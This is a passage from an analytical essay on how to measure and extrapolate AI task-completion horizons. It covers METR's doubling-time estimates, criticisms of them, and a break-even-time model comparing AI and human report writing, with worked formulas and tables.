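Witkin replies that the errors vary with task length. He argues that specialists might do long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, while very short tasks leave little room for improvement. Using specialists' times would then narrow the gap in completion time between long and short tasks, which would make the estimated doubling time longer. He also found that about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which could have raised success rates on some tasks more than on others.

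The limited evidence on human times suggests the opposite. Maintainers were 14 to 19 times as fast as contractors on repairs that took the maintainers 5 minutes, but only about 5.5 times as fast on one that took them 20. The SWE-bench times show a similar pattern. This makes sense if contractors spend much of their extra time learning how an unfamiliar program works, which they have to do whether the repair is small or large.

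Suppose specialists are 16 times as fast on tasks that take contractors 80 minutes, but only twice as fast on tasks that take contractors 80 hours. If the horizon of AI systems rises from 80 minutes to 80 hours in contractors' time over 41 months, it rises from 5 minutes to 40 hours in specialists' time. The doubling time is then 7 months in contractors' time and 4.6 months in specialists' time. Witkin is right that the choice of people can change the trend, but it could make the doubling time either shorter or longer.

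These comparisons cover only ten tasks, and contractors took no more than about three hours on any of them. Sorting the tasks by the maintainers' times or the annotators' estimates also tends to exaggerate the gap on short tasks, because some of them will have looked short by chance.

According to METR's January 2026 note, even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, the true lengths would span a factor of roughly 1,000. A doubling time of 7 months would become 9.3 months, a moderate change for such a large error.

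The recent part of the trend is less certain. According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, but only 31 of those tasks have human times of eight hours or more. A forecast for month-long work extrapolates the trend beyond these tasks.

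### How fast break-even time grows

For open-ended work, the best argument for trusting a trend comes from the quality-time curve. Suppose a person's report scores $a + b\ln t$ after $t$ hours, while an AI system's report scores $q_0$ today and gains $r$ points a year. After $y$ years, the break-even time is

$$h(y) = e^{(q_0 + ry - a)/b}$$

Each year multiplies it by $e^{r/b}$, so it doubles every

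$$\frac{b\ln 2}{r}\ \text{years}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the number of points a person gains by doubling their time, which is 5 for the policy report. If the AI gains a steady 10 points a year, its break-even time grows exponentially, doubling every six months from 8 hours now to 16 in six months and 32 in a year.

Errors in the level don't affect this growth. Better writers would shorten every break-even time by the same factor, and evaluators who favoured the AI's style would lengthen them all by the same factor, but the doubling time would still be six months. Renumbering the evaluators' scale wouldn't matter either. If 75 became 90, a report with that score would still tie with the same human reports.

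Lewis makes a similar calculation but draws a sceptical conclusion. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steadily improving AI systems will have exponentially growing horizons. The exponential curve would then reflect how long people take, and AI capability itself might not be growing exponentially. In his example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

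Someone who wants to know when an AI system's report will match a person's month of work can use the break-even time directly. Lewis is right that hours are a poor unit of capability, but this question doesn't require one.

His explanation creates more difficulty for anyone who wants to apply a trend from one kind of work to another. Suppose an AI system gains 10 points a year at three kinds of work:

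| Human gain per doubling of time | Break-even time doubles every |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 months |
| 5 points | 6 months |
| 2.5 points | 3 months |

The AI improves equally fast in all three cases, but its horizon grows fastest where people benefit least from extra time. A seven-month doubling time on software tasks is therefore no reason to expect the same on reports. Doubling times measured on office tasks are much shorter, partly because of the shallow slopes that Mertens and colleagues found.

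### When people stop improving

If the break-even time doubles every six months, the policy-report AI would go from 8 hours to 167 hours in about 2.2 years. Its report would then score 97 out of 100. On the logarithmic curve, an average writer would reach 100 after 256 hours, so the curve can't continue much beyond a month of work.

The curve could also flatten much sooner. Suppose the average writer's score levels off at 80, with the remaining gap halving every four hours, as in the earlier example. If the AI's score is $q$, its break-even time in hours is

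$$h = 1 + 4\log_2\frac{20}{80-q}$$

This becomes infinite when $q$ reaches 80. The table compares the two curves for an AI system that starts at 75 and gains 10 points a year.

| Time from now | AI's score | Break-even time, logarithmic curve | Break-even time, ceiling at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75 | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 months | 77.5 | 11 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 months | 79.2 | 14 hours | 19 hours |
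| 6 months | 80 | 16 hours | Infinite |
| 1 year | 85 | 32 hours | Infinite |

With the ceiling, the break-even time is only about 28 hours one week before it becomes infinite, so it gives almost no warning. After the first three months, the AI would take only three more to match any amount of the average writer's work, but a forecaster who fitted an exponential curve to those first three months would expect it to take 21 more to match a month of human work.

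The forecast could also be too early. If the AI's score stopped rising at 78, its break-even time would stay at about 12 hours on the logarithmic curve and 14 hours on the curve with a ceiling. Data from the first three months couldn't rule out any of these futures.

Kwa and colleagues expect horizons to become infinite for a different reason. An artificial general intelligence that had at least a 50% success rate on every task human experts can complete, whatever its length, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If such a system is ever built, the long-run trend must become faster than exponential. Such an infinite horizon would be evidence of very broad ability, whereas the infinite break-even time in the policy-report example shows only that average writers stop improving at 80, which may not be a very good score.

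Faster-than-exponential growth also makes software forecasts fragile. Suppose the next doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take $7/(1-0.95) = 140$ months in total, or nearly 12 years. If each takes 10% less time, the total would be 70 months, or less than 6 years. After four doublings, the two trends would be only about two months apart, so it would be very hard to tell which was correct.

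The January note for METR describes this problem in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. One setting in the model controls how much faster than exponentially horizons grow. Changing it can move the forecast date of the first AI system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on which value is right.

### What a software horizon can support

METR claims less than many people who cite its graph do. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast covers month-long software tasks, not Ngo's one-month AGI, although they think a system with such a horizon might be quite generally capable. They also say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether their results apply to real work, and their range of dates accounts for neither.

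The January note for METR still endorses the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to month-long tasks in about 2030. It treats the exact horizon of any particular model as less important. But it calls speculation about the effects of months-long horizons "fraught", partly because most work of that length involves other people and METR's tasks don't. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager, and METR has no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

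The sceptic's third premise, that broad automation requires a lot of open-ended work, is plausible but hard to quantify. Epoch AI cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the American economy can be done remotely, and software makes up a smaller share. The estimate doesn't separate open-ended tasks from those with an endpoint.

The lack of a fixed endpoint may not be the main obstacle to automating writing, design and analysis. Epoch AI points out that most emails take less than an hour to write and that AI systems can write reasonable ones. But an AI system can't answer a job offer properly without knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to discuss it, and a better definition of a finished email wouldn't supply that information.

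Horizons can also fail to carry over between fields even when every task has a clear endpoint. Epoch AI reports Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess strength to human time is speculative, but those computers couldn't do a day's work in an office. Sceptics are therefore right to doubt that a one-month horizon on software means AI systems can write reports that would take a person a month, but the missing endpoint is only one reason for doubt.

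The software trend is still some evidence of progress elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues found that AI success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. If the same improvements in AI systems help with reports, AI reports should get better as software horizons grow. To predict when AI reports will match a person's month of work, forecasters would also need to know how fast AI reports are improving and how much a person's report still improves between the first week and the fourth.
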